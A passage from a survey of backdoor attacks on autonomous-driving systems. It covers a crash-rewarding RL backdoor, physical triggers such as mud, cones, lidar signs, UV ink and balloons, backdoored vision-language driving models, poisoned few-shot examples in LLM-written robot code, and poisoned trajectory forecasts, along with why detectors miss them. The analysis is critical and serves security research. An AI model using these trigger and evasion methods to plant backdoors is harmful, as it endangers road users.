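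The policy's input is a table of numbers rather than camera images. The table has seven numbers for each of up to seven vehicles: a flag for whether the vehicle is in view, two numbers for position, two for velocity and two for direction. The policy picks one of five actions (turn left, turn right, cruise, speed up or slow down), and a conventional controller turns the choice into steering and throttle. The network combines a GRU with an attention layer, which gives more weight to the vehicles that matter most for the next decision.

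### Rewarding a crash for a short time

In normal training, the policy earns the reward

$$r=w_c r_c+w_s r_s+w_h\log\frac{d}{t_h v}$$

The w terms are positive weights, r_c is −1 after a crash and 0 otherwise, and r_s grows with speed up to the limit. The last term is positive when the distance d to the car in front is longer than the distance the ego vehicle covers in t_h = 1.2 seconds at its speed v, and negative when d is shorter.

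Once the trigger is complete, a malicious reward takes over:

$$r^{\dagger}=w_c^{\dagger}r_c^{\dagger}+w_h^{\dagger}\,\frac{d_{\max}-\min(d,d_{\max})}{d_{\max}}$$

Now r†_c is +1 after a crash, and the second term grows as the gap shrinks from d_max = 60 metres to zero. At 30 metres per second, a gap of six metres is dangerous and carries a heavy penalty under the normal reward, but under the malicious reward it earns 90% of the second term's maximum. The attack leaves the policy to learn how to hit something, which may mean accelerating towards a car ahead or turning into one alongside.

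The malicious reward lasts for a fixed number of steps, then the normal reward returns. If it stayed on, it would fill the training records with reckless driving, and the policy would drive worse even when no trigger appeared. Yu and Liu add that a permanent change would be easier to detect.

They describe the malicious reward as similar in size to the genuine one, but their weights give +2.5 for a crash, while a step of normal driving will rarely earn more than about 1. Anyone who read the training records would find unusually high rewards next to collisions. The attack stays hidden only because the attacker runs the training and nobody else sees the records.

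The order of the training examples also matters. The standard method, deep Q-learning, stores past experience in a replay memory and trains on records drawn from it at random. A record might include the attacker's car returning to its lane and a high reward for getting too close, but not the manoeuvres before it. The network could then learn to crash whenever a car changes lanes in this way. Yu and Liu avoided this by drawing unbroken sequences of up to about 30 steps.

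Longer sequences are more likely to contain the whole trigger and what follows. If together these take ten steps, a 30-step sequence contains them completely in 21 of the 39 positions where it overlaps them, while a ten-step sequence does so in only 1 of 19. Hausknecht and Stone describe a related problem in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* (2015). When training starts in the middle of an episode, the network's memory starts at zero, so it has trouble learning connections that extend beyond the sequence.

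### Results on three simulated roads

Yu and Liu ran their tests in highway-env, a simple driving simulator. The highway had four lanes and 40 other cars. On the two-way road, the ego vehicle had to overtake slower cars by using the oncoming lane. On the roundabout, it had to reach an exit through two lanes of circulating traffic.

Each training episode had a 30% chance of including an attack. The simulator looked for a car in a suitable position with enough room, drove it through the manoeuvres and then released it. The share of poisoned states was much lower, at about 2% (494 of 24,000) in a sample that the researchers later recorded from the trained policy.

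They trained the full network and two simpler ones, and counted a success when the ego vehicle crashed within the attack period:

| Test | Memory and attention | Memory only | Attention only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, first trigger | 100% | 39% | 4% |
| Highway, second trigger | 100% | 33% | 5% |
| Two-way road | 100% | 64% | 0% |
| Roundabout | 98.5% | 79% | 31% |

With the full network, crashes came on average 1.8 to 4.4 seconds after the trigger. The attention-only network, which had no memory, hardly ever responded on the highway or the two-way road, which fits the argument that a temporal trigger needs memory. Its results also serve as a rough control. A car that cuts in and then slows could cause accidents without any backdoor, but this network faced the same manoeuvres and crashed in at most 5% of cases on those two roads. The roundabout figures are harder to interpret because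 all the policies often crashed there. Yu and Liu do not report how an unpoisoned version of the full network copes with the trigger manoeuvres, which would have shown whether the manoeuvres alone made it crash.

Clean performance, measured by total reward per drive, changed by at most 3.1%. The largest change was in the roundabout, where the average reward fell from 8.27 to 8.01 and the collision rate rose from 20% to 24% of drives. Each test had only a few dozen drives, so chance could explain the difference.

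None of these policies was close to roadworthy. On the highway, the best clean policy crashed in 4% of its drives, which lasted about 39 seconds each, or roughly once every 16 minutes. A backdoor is easier to hide in a policy that crashes this often, and the results don't show whether an attacker could add the same backdoor to a much safer policy with as little loss of clean performance.

### Two detectors that missed the poisoned samples

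Both driving papers tried two existing detection methods designed for image classifiers. The spectral signature method finds the direction in which the network's internal activations vary most and flags samples that lie far out along it. Activation clustering sorts the activations into two groups, one of which is meant to contain the poisoned samples.

Neither method worked on *Stop-and-Go*. The poisoned samples lay within the spread of the clean ones, and a score for how cleanly the data split into two groups was 0.75 with the poisoned samples and 0.74 without them. Yu and Liu applied the methods to their 24,000 recorded states, separately for each of the five actions, and the poisoned samples again overlapped with the clean ones. For some actions, the clusters were nearly the reverse of the true grouping.

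Yu and Liu attribute the failure of the two methods, both borrowed from image classification, to the nature of the attack. In a poisoned image set, each triggered picture has one wrong label, while their trigger and the harmful actions are both spread over a series of states. They conclude that a working defence would have to examine sequences, but their test leaves open whether a detector built for sequences would succeed. The test favoured the defender by including the trigger in the recorded data, which a customer who receives a finished policy would not have. Yu and Liu also did not try further training on clean drives, though this had partly weakened the backdoor in three of the four *BACKDOORL* games.

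### From exact numbers to real sensors

The simulator gives the policy exact positions and speeds, but a real car has to estimate them from cameras, radar or lidar, with some error. Some speed conditions in the highway triggers are only one metre per second wide, so the attacker would have to stay within about 2 kilometres per hour of the planned speed while changing lanes.

If the attacker drives perfectly but the ego vehicle's speed estimates have a typical error (standard deviation) of 0.5 metres per second, each estimate falls within the required range 68% of the time, and three in a row do so only 32% of the time. A trained network probably responds more gradually than the written formula, which would help the attacker, and training with noisy estimates could help further. Both would also make it easier for an ordinary driver to trigger the backdoor accidentally. In the recorded highway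 run, other cars made similar movements from the wrong positions without causing a crash, but Yu and Liu report no false activation rate.

The attacker also needs extensive access. Yu and Liu assume that a developer has outsourced the training, so the attacker can control the simulated cars, replace the reward and choose how to sample the training data. An attacker who can only alter a dataset, as in *BAFFLE*, could not carry out the *Don't Watch Me* attack in this form.

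Yu, Liu and three co-authors again used autonomous driving as their test case in a peer-reviewed article, *A Spatiotemporal Backdoor Attack Against Behavior-Oriented Decision Makers in Metaverse* (2024). *A Spatiotemporal Stealthy Backdoor Attack against Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies the same combination of a logical formula and a series of actions to teams of agents, with an enemy unit in a game such as StarCraft replacing the attacker's car. Chen and colleagues later built a trigger from several cars at once.

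## 2022 to 2026: ordinary objects as triggers on the road

Movement triggers need a driver who can position a car precisely, and a printed patch looks out of place and shrinks to a few pixels at braking distance. From 2022, several groups tried using objects that people expect to see on or near a road as triggers, such as traffic cones, mud, cardboard boxes and balloons. An attacker can find such an object almost anywhere, and a passer-by has little reason to report it. But the object may also appear when no attacker is around.

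Most of these experiments measured only the first error, such as a misplaced lane line, a missing car or a wrong sentence, and left out the planning and control software that could turn it into a manoeuvre.

### Cones and mud that shift the lane

A lane detector finds the lane lines in a camera image, and a lane-keeping controller steers midway between them. Han, Xu and colleagues attacked such detectors with traffic cones as the trigger in *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2022). BadLANE, which Zhang, Liu and colleagues introduced in 2024, used mud on the road instead. Mud has no fixed outline, so a model has to learn its texture rather than an exact shape, which should help the attack work when the view changes.

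*Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025, later presented at CVPR 2026) introduced an attack called DBALD. It adds mud or a cone to road photographs using a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. Two penalties keep the lane structure and the rest of the scene consistent. The poisoned images train the detector either to miss lane lines or to put them in the wrong place. Across four detectors, DBALD's success rate was on average 10.87% higher than that of earlier methods.

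DBALD puts the trigger where a change in the image would disturb the detector most. For each position u in the image, it measures

$$H(u)=\left\lVert\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_u}\right\rVert$$

where x_u is the pixel at that position and ℓ is the penalty for a lane error. The trigger goes on the part of the road where H is largest. This helps less than one might expect. On a detector called RESA, the attack succeeded 76.9% of the time with the calculated position and 69.4% with a random one.

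The supplement to *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* also has results at several poisoning rates on CULane, a public set of road images:

| Poisoning rate | LaneATT: clean accuracy | LaneATT: attack success | RESA: clean accuracy | RESA: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (177 images) | 75.3% | 64.3% | 80.0% | 68.2% |
| 5% | 75.1% | 73.5% | 79.1% | 75.5% |
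| 10% | 74.2% | 74.2% | 77.4% | 76.9% |
| 15% | 73.2% | 73.1% | 77.2% | 76.5% |

Beyond 5% the attacker gains very little, while clean accuracy keeps falling. The trigger's size and the lighting matter more. With LaneATT, mud covering 40 by 40 pixels succeeded in 74.2% of cases, while mud covering 10 by 10 pixels succeeded in only 32.2%. At night, the mud's success rate on the same detector fell from 74.5% to 67.4%. Cones held up better in the dark, probably because they are easier to see.

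These figures come from edited images. On 50 real samples with mud, the attack succeeded 62% of the time. DBALD's developers also placed a cone at different points in four real driving scenes and saw the intended lane errors. Both tests measured lane detection, not steering.

### From a misplaced line to the edge of the lane

A rough calculation shows what a lane error could do to the car. Suppose the detector shifts both lines sideways by D = 1 metre while a cone is in view, and the controller moves the car towards the false centre with a time constant τ of one second. The car's drift after t seconds is

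$$y(t)=D\,\big(1-e^{-t/\tau}\big)$$

A cone 70 centimetres tall is 20 pixels high at 35 metres with the same camera as in the sticker calculation (a focal length of 1,000 pixels). At 72 kilometres per hour, the car goes from 35 metres to 5 metres away in 1.5 seconds and drifts 0.78 metres. A car 1.9 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.8 metres to spare on each side, so its wheels would almost touch the line before the cone left the picture and the car steered back.

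This assumes that the attack works in every frame. If it worked in three out of four, the drift would be closer to 0.6 metres, and software that averages the lane position over time would reduce it further. A row of cones, such as those at roadworks, would prolong the error.

The car's behaviour is harder to predict when the lane lines disappear altogether. One controller may continue along the last lane it detected, while another may hand control back to the driver.

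### Objects that hide a car from lidar

A lidar sensor returns a cloud of points, each with a position and a brightness. These points come from the shapes and surfaces of real objects, so an attacker can't edit them the way they would edit pixels. In *Towards Backdoor Attacks against LiDAR Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2022) therefore added points instead of changing existing ones. Their trigger is the cluster of points from a common object, such as a cardboard box or a cargo bag. In the poisoned scenes, they altered the bounding box of a nearby vehicle so that the model learns to miss any vehicle with this object. The attacker's goal is to make the model miss a car ahead, which could lead to a rear-end collision.

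The attacker contributes data and knows the design of the victim's model, but doesn't control training. The attacker uses a substitute model to find a good position for the trigger. In a stealthier version, the added points sit inside fake clusters that look like vehicles to the model but not to a person. On a public dataset, more than 90% of attacks could succeed while accuracy on clean data fell by less than 10%. A drop near 10% would be much easier to notice than the losses in most of the camera attacks. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues also report high success on a real lidar test rig.

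In *MOBA*, Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues (2026) looked for a smaller object that would still stand out to the sensor. They coated a thin metal plate in titanium dioxide, a white pigment that scatters laser light in many directions, and disguised it as a "Baby on Board" sign in a car's rear window. Glass returns few points, so the plate is conspicuous in the point cloud but looks ordinary to people.

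To copy the plate into training data, they had to estimate how bright it would appear from an unknown angle. They started with a standard formula for rough surfaces and averaged over the angles, which gives

$$\bar R=\frac{\rho}{\pi}\left(A+\frac{4B}{3\pi}\right)$$

where ρ is how strongly the material scatters light, and A and B depend on the roughness of its surface. The factor 4/(3π) is the product of two averages, 1/π for the sideways angle and 4/3 for the angles of arrival and reflection. With this estimate, the attack scored 95.9% on a model that combines lidar and camera data. Random brightness values in the training data still gave 91.8%, so the careful estimate added only about four points.

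They also gave the simulated plate fewer points at greater distances. A lidar with beams 0.2 degrees apart horizontally and 0.4 degrees vertically gets about 25 points from a plate of 30 by 20 centimetres at 10 metres, but only about six at 20 metres. A car needs roughly 20 metres to stop from 50 kilometres per hour, so the model has to react to very few points.

Chaturvedi and colleagues poisoned a small part of KITTI, a driving dataset with 3,712 training samples, and trained the models on it. They then tested the models on about 500 real lidar and camera recordings of a car carrying the plate. The attack score averaged 93.5% across four models, and clean performance was about 90%. The attack score mostly measures how much the detected box shrank, not how often the car disappeared. In a separate test on one model, VoxelNet, 95.3% of the boxes disappeared.

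A missing box gives the planner no reason to brake. A shrunken box matters most at close range. If the box around a 4.5-metre car shrank by 94% towards its centre, the rear bumper would appear about 2.1 metres farther away. This error is small on a motorway but could cause a collision in queuing traffic.

The unaltered camera images did not protect the combined model, because it had learned from poisoned labels for both sensors together. A separate camera detector trained on clean labels might still have detected the car. *MOBA* also compares its results with those of the 2022 box attack, which scored only 34% to 43%. That comparison is unfair to the earlier method because Chaturvedi and colleagues replaced its bulky object with their own flat sign.

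### A trigger that appears under a lamp

An object left beside the road may disappear before the target car arrives. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *FRBAT* that people can notice and remove cones, mud and stickers. This objection to such triggers is strongest for a strange sticker on a sign and weaker for a cone, which most people would leave alone. It hardly applies to a sign inside the attacker's own car.

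Their alternative is a patch of fluorescent ink on a traffic sign. The ink is invisible in ordinary light and glows green under an ultraviolet lamp. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the attack succeeded on about 97% of edited images in each of three traffic-sign datasets, averaged over four classifiers. On clean images, the backdoored classifiers were on average at least as accurate as those without the backdoor, for example 96.40% against 96.38% on the German set.

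In outdoor tests with a real sign, the attack worked at least 90% of the time at 1 and 2 metres by day, but the pattern was not clearly visible at 3 metres. At night it worked up to 4 metres, where success fell to 50% at the worst angle. Wu and colleagues attribute the limit to ultraviolet light weakening with distance. The trigger is hidden before the attack, but someone with a lamp would therefore have to stand very close to the sign as the target car approached, where they could be seen. The tests scored the classifier's label and did not involve a car reading the sign while driving.

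### A red balloon and the advice to accelerate

A vision-language model takes images and a written question and answers in text. Some experimental driving systems use one to make decisions, such as whether to slow down, and use conventional software to carry them out. A backdoor in the model can make it give a dangerous instruction in a fluent sentence.

Ni, Ye and colleagues built such a backdoor, BadVLMDriver, in *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models* (2024). The attacker supplies the finished model and therefore controls its training. The team took 3,000 front-camera images from nuScenes and used an image editor to add a trigger object to each one. A language model then rewrote the original answer for each image to recommend sudden braking or acceleration. Each altered example had an unaltered counterpart, so half of the 6,000 training examples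 contained the trigger.

The clean counterparts and the rewritten answers both helped limit the target answer to images with the trigger. Without the clean counterparts, the model gave the target answer on 96% to 100% of images with no added trigger. With one fixed sentence in place of the individually rewritten answers, it did so on 35% to 83%. In both cases, the model had mostly learned to repeat the attacker's answer regardless of the image.

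With the full method, the team tested two models, LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, on 1,000 other nuScenes images with objects edited in. The balloon made LLaVA-1.5 recommend acceleration 89.5% of the time in the main results and 83.3% in a later comparison of what appears to be the same set-up. Other objects had lower success rates, down to 57.8% for a fire hydrant with the same model and target action. LLaVA-1.5's scores on two standard tests of answering questions about pictures fell by less than half a percentage point, from 79.83% to no lower than 79.55% on one and from 63.28% to no lower than 62.87% on the other.

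In the best-known result, LLaVA-1.5 recommended sudden acceleration for 92% of 100 real photographs of people with red balloons. When the target action was sudden braking, the balloon worked in 70% of the photographs. A football worked in 92% for both actions, but was tested on only 25 photographs. The cone results, 70% and 65%, can't come from the stated 25 photographs if each counted as a success or a failure, because neither percentage of 25 is a whole number.

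The tests did not use a vehicle. A planner that obeyed the advice would accelerate towards a pedestrian, but one that checked it against its own map of obstacles might refuse. The backdoor was also easier to remove than some earlier ones, because further training on 3,000 clean images reduced the football trigger's success rate to almost zero.

### Reflections that lengthen an answer

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to delay the model's decision without changing it in *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving*. Their trigger is a faint reflection of an object, such as a car, a bicycle or a bird, laid over the front-camera image. In the poisoned examples, the correct answer comes after a long irrelevant passage, either a funny story or a notice about a software update.

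They poisoned 10% of the images from DriveLM, a set of questions and answers about nuScenes scenes, and trained two models, one with 2 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. The attack often failed. The smaller model produced the unwanted passage in 0% to 46% of triggered cases and the larger one in 13% to 43%, depending on the reflection and the passage. With a bicycle reflection, poisoning 20% of the images raised the larger model's success rate to 71%. A combined score for answer quality fell slightly, from 57.8 at 5% poisoning to 55.3 at 20%.

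In one case, the average answer grew from 177 words to 229. Liu, Wang and colleagues counted words but did not time the model or simulate a drive. At 50 tokens (word fragments) per second, the extra 52 words would take about 1.4 seconds, during which a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels 19 metres. But the ordinary 177-word answer would already take nearly five seconds, so a developer could not rely on such a model for emergency braking even without a backdoor. A limit on answer length would also prevent most of the delay.

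### Graffiti and a question in Chinese

In *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to add graffiti to walls in the camera images and translated the question to the model from English into another language, such as Chinese. The backdoor is supposed to activate only when both cues are present.

They trained two sizes of a driving model on DriveLM data. The abstract reports 90% success at a poisoning rate of 10%, but the detailed results are different:

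| Poisoning rate | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 75% | 75% |
| 5% | 85% | 95% |
| 10% | 100% | 100% |
| Average | 86.7% | 90.0% |

The 90% is the larger model's average over three poisoning rates. All the individual success rates in the paper are multiples of 5%, so there may have been only 20 triggered test cases, in which case a five-point difference is a single case.

The change of language was much more effective than the graffiti. In separately trained versions, graffiti alone succeeded in 30% of cases on the smaller model and 12% on the larger one, while the language change alone succeeded in 85% and 95%. This limits the attack on the road, because an attacker can paint a wall but normally can't choose the question, which comes from the driving software. If passengers can question the car directly, one could supply the language part of the trigger by asking in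 Chinese, but a Chinese-speaking passenger would also do so unintentionally.

Results on clean inputs were mixed, although the paper claims that the backdoor improves the model. On the larger model, BLEU-1, a score based on the share of an answer's words that also occur in a reference answer, rose from 57.1 to an average of 63.6. ROUGE-L, which rewards words in the right order, and CIDEr, which gives more weight to informative words, fell in every comparison with the unpoisoned model. On the larger model, ROUGE-L fell from 70.7 to an average of 69.1, and CIDEr from 3.10 to 3.00.

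Wang, Liang and colleagues suggest that the graffiti and the second language made the model more robust. But BLEU-1 also rose at 10% poisoning with three older triggers that used neither, including a simple patch, so something else about the poisoned training probably explains at least part of the gain.

### Generated code and a test on a vehicle

Some robots run short programs that a large language model writes from a user's task description and a few worked examples. These programs call functions for seeing and moving. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Compromising Embodied Agents with Contextual Backdoor Attacks*, poisoned a few of the worked examples. This leaves the language model's weights unchanged, so the hidden rule comes from the prompt, whereas the other attacks here plant it through training.

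The attack has two stages. A certain word in the user's request leads the model to write a program with a hidden defect. The program then runs normally until the robot's camera detects a certain object, which activates the defect. The attacker also has to supply the function that carries out the harmful action and give it a harmless description. The tests covered robot planning, robot arms and questions about images, using the language models GPT-3.5-turbo, Davinci-002 and Gemini.

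This backdoor leaves a program that a person can read, unlike the weights of a neural network. A developer who reviewed the code before running it might notice an unexplained condition or function call, but one who generates a new program for every request probably would not.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues also tried the attack on real autonomous vehicles, which reportedly recognised the trigger in 8 of 10 attempts. With so few trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 97%. Recognising the trigger is also only one step towards a dangerous manoeuvre.

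| Attack | Physical test | What the researchers scored |
|---|---|---|
| *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* | Real mud and cones in road scenes | Detected lanes |
| Zhang, Zhu and colleagues | Lidar test rig | Missed vehicles |
| Chaturvedi and colleagues | About 500 recordings of a car with the sign | Size or absence of the detected box |
| Wu and colleagues | Real sign and ultraviolet lamp | Sign label |
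| Ni and colleagues | Photographs of real objects | Recommended action in text |
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | None; edited images | Unwanted text and number of words |
| Wang, Liang and colleagues | None; edited images | Target text |
| Liu, Zhou and colleagues | Real vehicle | Recognition of the trigger, reportedly 8 of 10 |

Tests of the first seven attacks in the table did not measure manoeuvres, so their success rates are not comparable with the crash rates in *Don't Watch Me*, where the policy drove in a highway simulator.

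### Why common objects activate backdoors by accident

The earlier linear model of a patch assumed that no clean example contained the trigger. An ordinary object breaks that assumption. Let e be the share of training examples that are poisoned and c the share that contain a genuine cone with a correct label. If p = 1 marks any cone, training by least squares now gives

$$v=\frac{e}{e+c}\,a^{*}$$

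so genuine cones weaken the backdoor. DBALD's developers found cone-like shapes in 129 clean images. If these belong to the same dataset as the 177 images that make up a poisoning rate of 1%, the model would learn 58% of the target action at that rate and 93% at a rate of 10%. A real network may get around this by learning some difference between the attacker's cones and the genuine ones.

They found no mud-like textures in the clean images, so nothing in those images would weaken a backdoor that reacts to mud. But real roads get muddy, especially near farms and building sites. If a developer's test images come from the same source as the training images, they will lack mud too, and the backdoored model will pass the test and then misplace lanes on an ordinary wet day. If real mud matches the trigger exactly, this is not strictly a false activation, but it still exposes the attack.

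Road tests would quickly reveal a backdoor with a very common trigger. If a test fleet drove 10,000 kilometres and passed a cone every 20 kilometres, a backdoor that reacted to any cone 70% of the time would cause about 350 errors. If the trigger appeared by chance only once in a million kilometres, the expected number of errors would be 0.007. Tests would also quickly reveal a backdoor triggered by a delivery rider, as in one of the later attacks, in any city where riders are common.

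In Ni and colleagues' tests, the model with the cone trigger wrongly advised sudden braking on 3.7% of ordinary images, the highest false activation rate they reported, though some of those street scenes may have contained real cones. The model with the balloon trigger wrongly advised sudden acceleration on 1.1% of ordinary images in the main results. The paper's introduction instead pairs the 92% success rate with a false activation rate of 0.3%, which is the figure in a later comparison. If a car consulted the model every two seconds and the errors were evenly spread, a 1.1% rate would mean false advice to accelerate about every three minutes. The team did not report tests with similar objects, such as a blue balloon or a red ball, so these rates leave out many important cases.

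DBALD's supplement gives a false-positive rate of 8.2% on data without triggers. The rate is based on LPIPS, which uses a neural network to measure how different two images look. Natural patterns that score below a threshold count as too similar to the trigger. The rate therefore measures how well the threshold separates natural patterns from the trigger. It does not clearly refer to lane errors, and the detector might react to more or fewer natural patterns than the threshold flags.

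In the reflection attack, a model trained to react to a bicycle's reflection also reacted to a motorbike's, and some models responded to quite different objects. Liu, Wang and colleagues present this as a strength of the attack because the attacker does not have to reproduce the exact reflection. It also means that ordinary reflections from windscreens and wet roads could activate the backdoor by chance.

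An attacker can make the trigger more specific by requiring two things at once. If each appears in 1% of scenes, independently of the other, they appear together in one scene in 10,000. But the attacker then has to arrange both, and the sensors have to pick up both in time.

Another way is to choose an object that looks common to people but unusual to the sensor, as Chaturvedi and colleagues did with their coated plate. On the model that combined lidar and camera, the titanium dioxide sign scored 95.9%, but similar signs printed on paper scored between 46% and 51%. An ordinary "Baby on Board" sign could therefore partly activate the backdoor.

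## 2023 to 2024: poisoned forecasts of other cars' paths

A car can detect all the vehicles nearby and still make a dangerous move if it misjudges where they will go next. The prediction stage forecasts each vehicle's path over the next few seconds from its recent path and, usually, a map. In 2023, two research groups trained prediction models that gave a false forecast when a nearby car drove in a particular way.

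These attacks involve the ego vehicle, the attacker's car and a third car whose path the model is forecasting. The attacker's car moves in a way that serves as the trigger, and the model then makes a false forecast for the third car, whose driver does nothing unusual. The movement triggers of 2020 to 2022 and the coordinated cars that Chen and colleagues used in 2025 instead act on the driving policy.

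### How a false forecast changes the plan

A planner typically compares several possible paths for the ego vehicle and rejects any that would bring it too close to another car. If e_t is the ego vehicle's planned position at time t, p̂_t is the other car's forecast position and d is the minimum safe distance, an acceptable path satisfies

$$\lVert e_t-\hat p_t\rVert > d\quad\text{for every } t$$

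The planner has no access to the other car's true future position, so this test is only as good as the forecast.

Suppose the ego vehicle is waiting to turn across the path of an oncoming car 40 metres away, travelling at 10 metres per second. The oncoming car will arrive in four seconds and the turn takes five, so the ego vehicle should wait. A false forecast might show the oncoming car braking evenly to a halt over six seconds, stopping after 30 metres, 10 metres short of the crossing point. The planner would then accept the turn. The ego vehicle would still be in the oncoming lane when the real car arrived, and they would crash unless the other driver braked.

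The model can also make the opposite error and forecast that a car alongside is about to cut in when it isn't. The ego vehicle may then brake hard for no reason and be hit from behind.

### Four kinds of trigger

In *Manipulating Trajectory Prediction with Backdoors* (2023), Messaoud, Grosse and colleagues attacked Autobot, a publicly available prediction model that uses attention layers to relate vehicles to one another and to the map. They trained it on nuScenes, a dataset of 1,000 20-second scenes from Boston and Singapore. The training set has 32,186 examples, each with two seconds of past movement and six seconds of future movement to forecast. The attacker can alter some of these examples, including the recorded future paths, but cannot otherwise influence training. On the road, the attacker can only drive a car near the victim.

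Messaoud and her co-authors sorted triggers into four types. A spatial trigger is a car in a particular place, which in their tests was 25 metres ahead of or behind the third car. A temporal trigger is a movement such as braking, which they inserted at random positions around the third car. A behavioural trigger is two cars making the same movement at once. A composite trigger combines these elements, for example a car that brakes at a set place behind the third car.

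For the braking movement, they calculated the distance the attacker's car has covered after t seconds as

$$s(t)=v_0\left(t-\frac{t^2}{2t'}\right)$$

where v₀ is its initial speed and t′ is the time it takes to stop, which they set to two seconds. A car travelling at 10 metres per second covers 7.5 metres in the first second and another 2.5 in the next, so it stops after 10 metres. At constant speed it would have gone 20.

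They based the formula on friction to keep the trigger physically possible. But the car always stops in two seconds, so its deceleration, v₀/t′, rises with its initial speed. From 10 m/s, the deceleration is 5 m/s², which is firm braking. From 20 m/s, it is 10 m/s², more than ordinary tyres can manage even on a dry road. The trigger is therefore practical only at city speeds, and even then the attacker has to make an emergency stop in traffic.

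In most of the tests, the target action was a forecast that the third car would brake along its existing path. In others, it was a forecast that the car would curve to the right.

### Common patterns make poor triggers

Messaoud and colleagues measured how far the model's forecast was from the attacker's chosen path when the trigger was present. A small distance means that the backdoor works. For a model without a backdoor, this distance averaged about 8.4 metres in the braking test, and its ordinary forecasting error on clean data was 3.5 metres. At a poisoning rate of 30%, the results were:

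| Trigger | ADE on clean data | ADE from the attacker's path | FDE from the attacker's path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car 25 m ahead or behind | 3.9 m | 3.4 m | 6.0 m |
| Braking car at a random position | 5.2 m | 4.1 m | 8.8 m |
| Car that slows, speeds up and slows again | 3.8 m | 2.9 m | 4.9 m |
| Two cars moving in step | about 3.5 m (at 10% poisoning) | 2.4 m | 8.2 m |

The braking trigger was the hardest to learn. At 10% poisoning, the forecasts were on average 6.4 metres from the attacker's path. At 30% they came closer, but the error on clean data had risen from 3.5 metres to more than 5, which a developer would probably notice. Triggers based only on the other car's position also worked poorly at 10%, with forecasts on average 5.6 metres from the attacker's path for a car ahead and 5.9 for one behind.

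Messaoud and colleagues suggest that the spatial triggers failed at low poisoning rates because the clean data already contain cars in those positions. Real traffic cones weakened a cone trigger in the same way, by the factor e/(e + c), where e is the share of poisoned examples and c the share of clean ones that contain the trigger. Suppose 10% of clean examples have a car in the trigger position and 5% have a nearby car braking in the required way. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the linear model would learn a third of the target action from a trigger based on position alone and half from one based on braking alone. If the two occur independently, only 0.5% of clean examples contain both, and the model would learn 91% of the action from a trigger that combines them.

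The slow-fast-slow pattern, which Messaoud and colleagues found by searching nuScenes for rare movements, fits this explanation. Another advantage over braking was that the pattern was identical in every poisoned example, while the braking path changed with the car's speed. However, the attacker has to drive at exactly the recorded speeds.

They judged the behavioural trigger the most effective but did not pursue it, because the attacker would have to drive two cars in step. The table only partly supports this. The behavioural trigger has the lowest average distance from the attacker's path, but its end point is 8.2 metres away, farther than with a car in a fixed position.

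### A car that brakes from behind

The composite trigger needed much less poisoned data. With 5% of the training examples poisoned, or about 1,600, the forecasts under the trigger were about as close to the attacker's path as ordinary forecasts are to the true path. The error on clean data rose by less than a metre.

A forecast near the attacker's path could also be near the true path, so Messaoud and colleagues measured how far the triggered forecasts were from the path the third car took. With the braking target, the average error rose from 3.5 to 6.7 metres and the end-point error from 8.1 to 16.4 metres. The curve had a weaker effect. The average error rose from 3.5 to 4.6 metres, and the end-point error rose by 3.7 metres, from 8.0 to 11.7, which is still more than the width of a narrow city lane.

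The attack worked with the attacker's car behind the third car. Drivers mostly respond to what is ahead of them, so a car braking behind should barely affect the forecast. The model did not account for cause and effect, so it learned the false link from the poisoned data. This position also helps the attacker because an investigator would have little reason to connect the car at the back with the ego vehicle's mistake.

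Autobot never learned the attacker's paths precisely. Even when every training example was poisoned with the braking pair, its average error stayed above two metres. The target path depends on the third car's speed and route, so the model has to predict a different path in each scene. Such an imprecise false forecast may still disturb a planner, but an attacker couldn't use it to direct the ego vehicle to an exact spot.

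### One good forecast can hide four bad ones

Modern prediction models usually forecast several possible paths for each car, since a car approaching a junction might turn or go straight on. Researchers commonly score these models by minADE, which counts only the forecast closest to the path the car actually took, so a model isn't penalised for also predicting a turn that the driver could have made but didn't.

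Scoring a model only on its most accurate forecast can also hide a backdoor. Suppose a model makes five forecasts for a car that drives straight on, with average errors of 0.9, 1.1, 1.4, 1.8 and 7.0 metres. The last forecast falsely shows the car turning into the ego vehicle's lane. The model still scores 0.9 metres, as it would if that forecast were nearly right, but a cautious planner that avoids all five paths would brake for the false turn. Messaoud and colleagues raised the possibility that an attack could affect only the forecasts the score ignores, but left a detailed test to future work.

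The same scoring makes attacks look more effective than they are. With five forecasts, a model trained without the trigger came within 3.3 metres of the braking path and 2.7 metres of the curve on average, because one of the forecasts happened to be close. A small distance from the attacker's path is therefore weak evidence of a backdoor. Messaoud and colleagues provide stronger evidence by plotting two randomly chosen scenes, using models with 30% poisoning. When the trigger appeared, all the forecasts turned in the curve scene and became much shorter in the braking scene.

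A 2024 revision proposed the miss rate as a clearer measure of success. A set of forecasts counts as a miss when none of them ends within a given distance of the true end point. The result for each set is yes or no, but one correct forecast out of five is enough to prevent a miss.

### Looking for the poisoned examples

A developer who has the training data can check it before or during training. Messaoud and colleagues tested three such checks against the composite trigger.

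The first check compared the recorded paths with the map. If a car was really driving straight, adding a curve to its path often takes it off the road. Off-road events rose from 5% in clean data to 9% at a poisoning rate of 10%, and to about 17% at 30%. The braking target caused no such increase, since the car slows down without leaving its lane. Its share of off-road events fell slightly, to 4% and 3% at those rates. An attacker who knows about the check can also choose a curve that stays on the road.

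Masking hides part of the input during training so that the model can't rely on any one detail. Hiding each of the other cars with a probability of 75% had the strongest effect. At 10% poisoning, it left the triggered forecasts an average of 7.5 metres from the attacker's path, only about a metre closer than the forecasts of a model with no backdoor. At 30% poisoning, the distance grew by just 0.8 metres.

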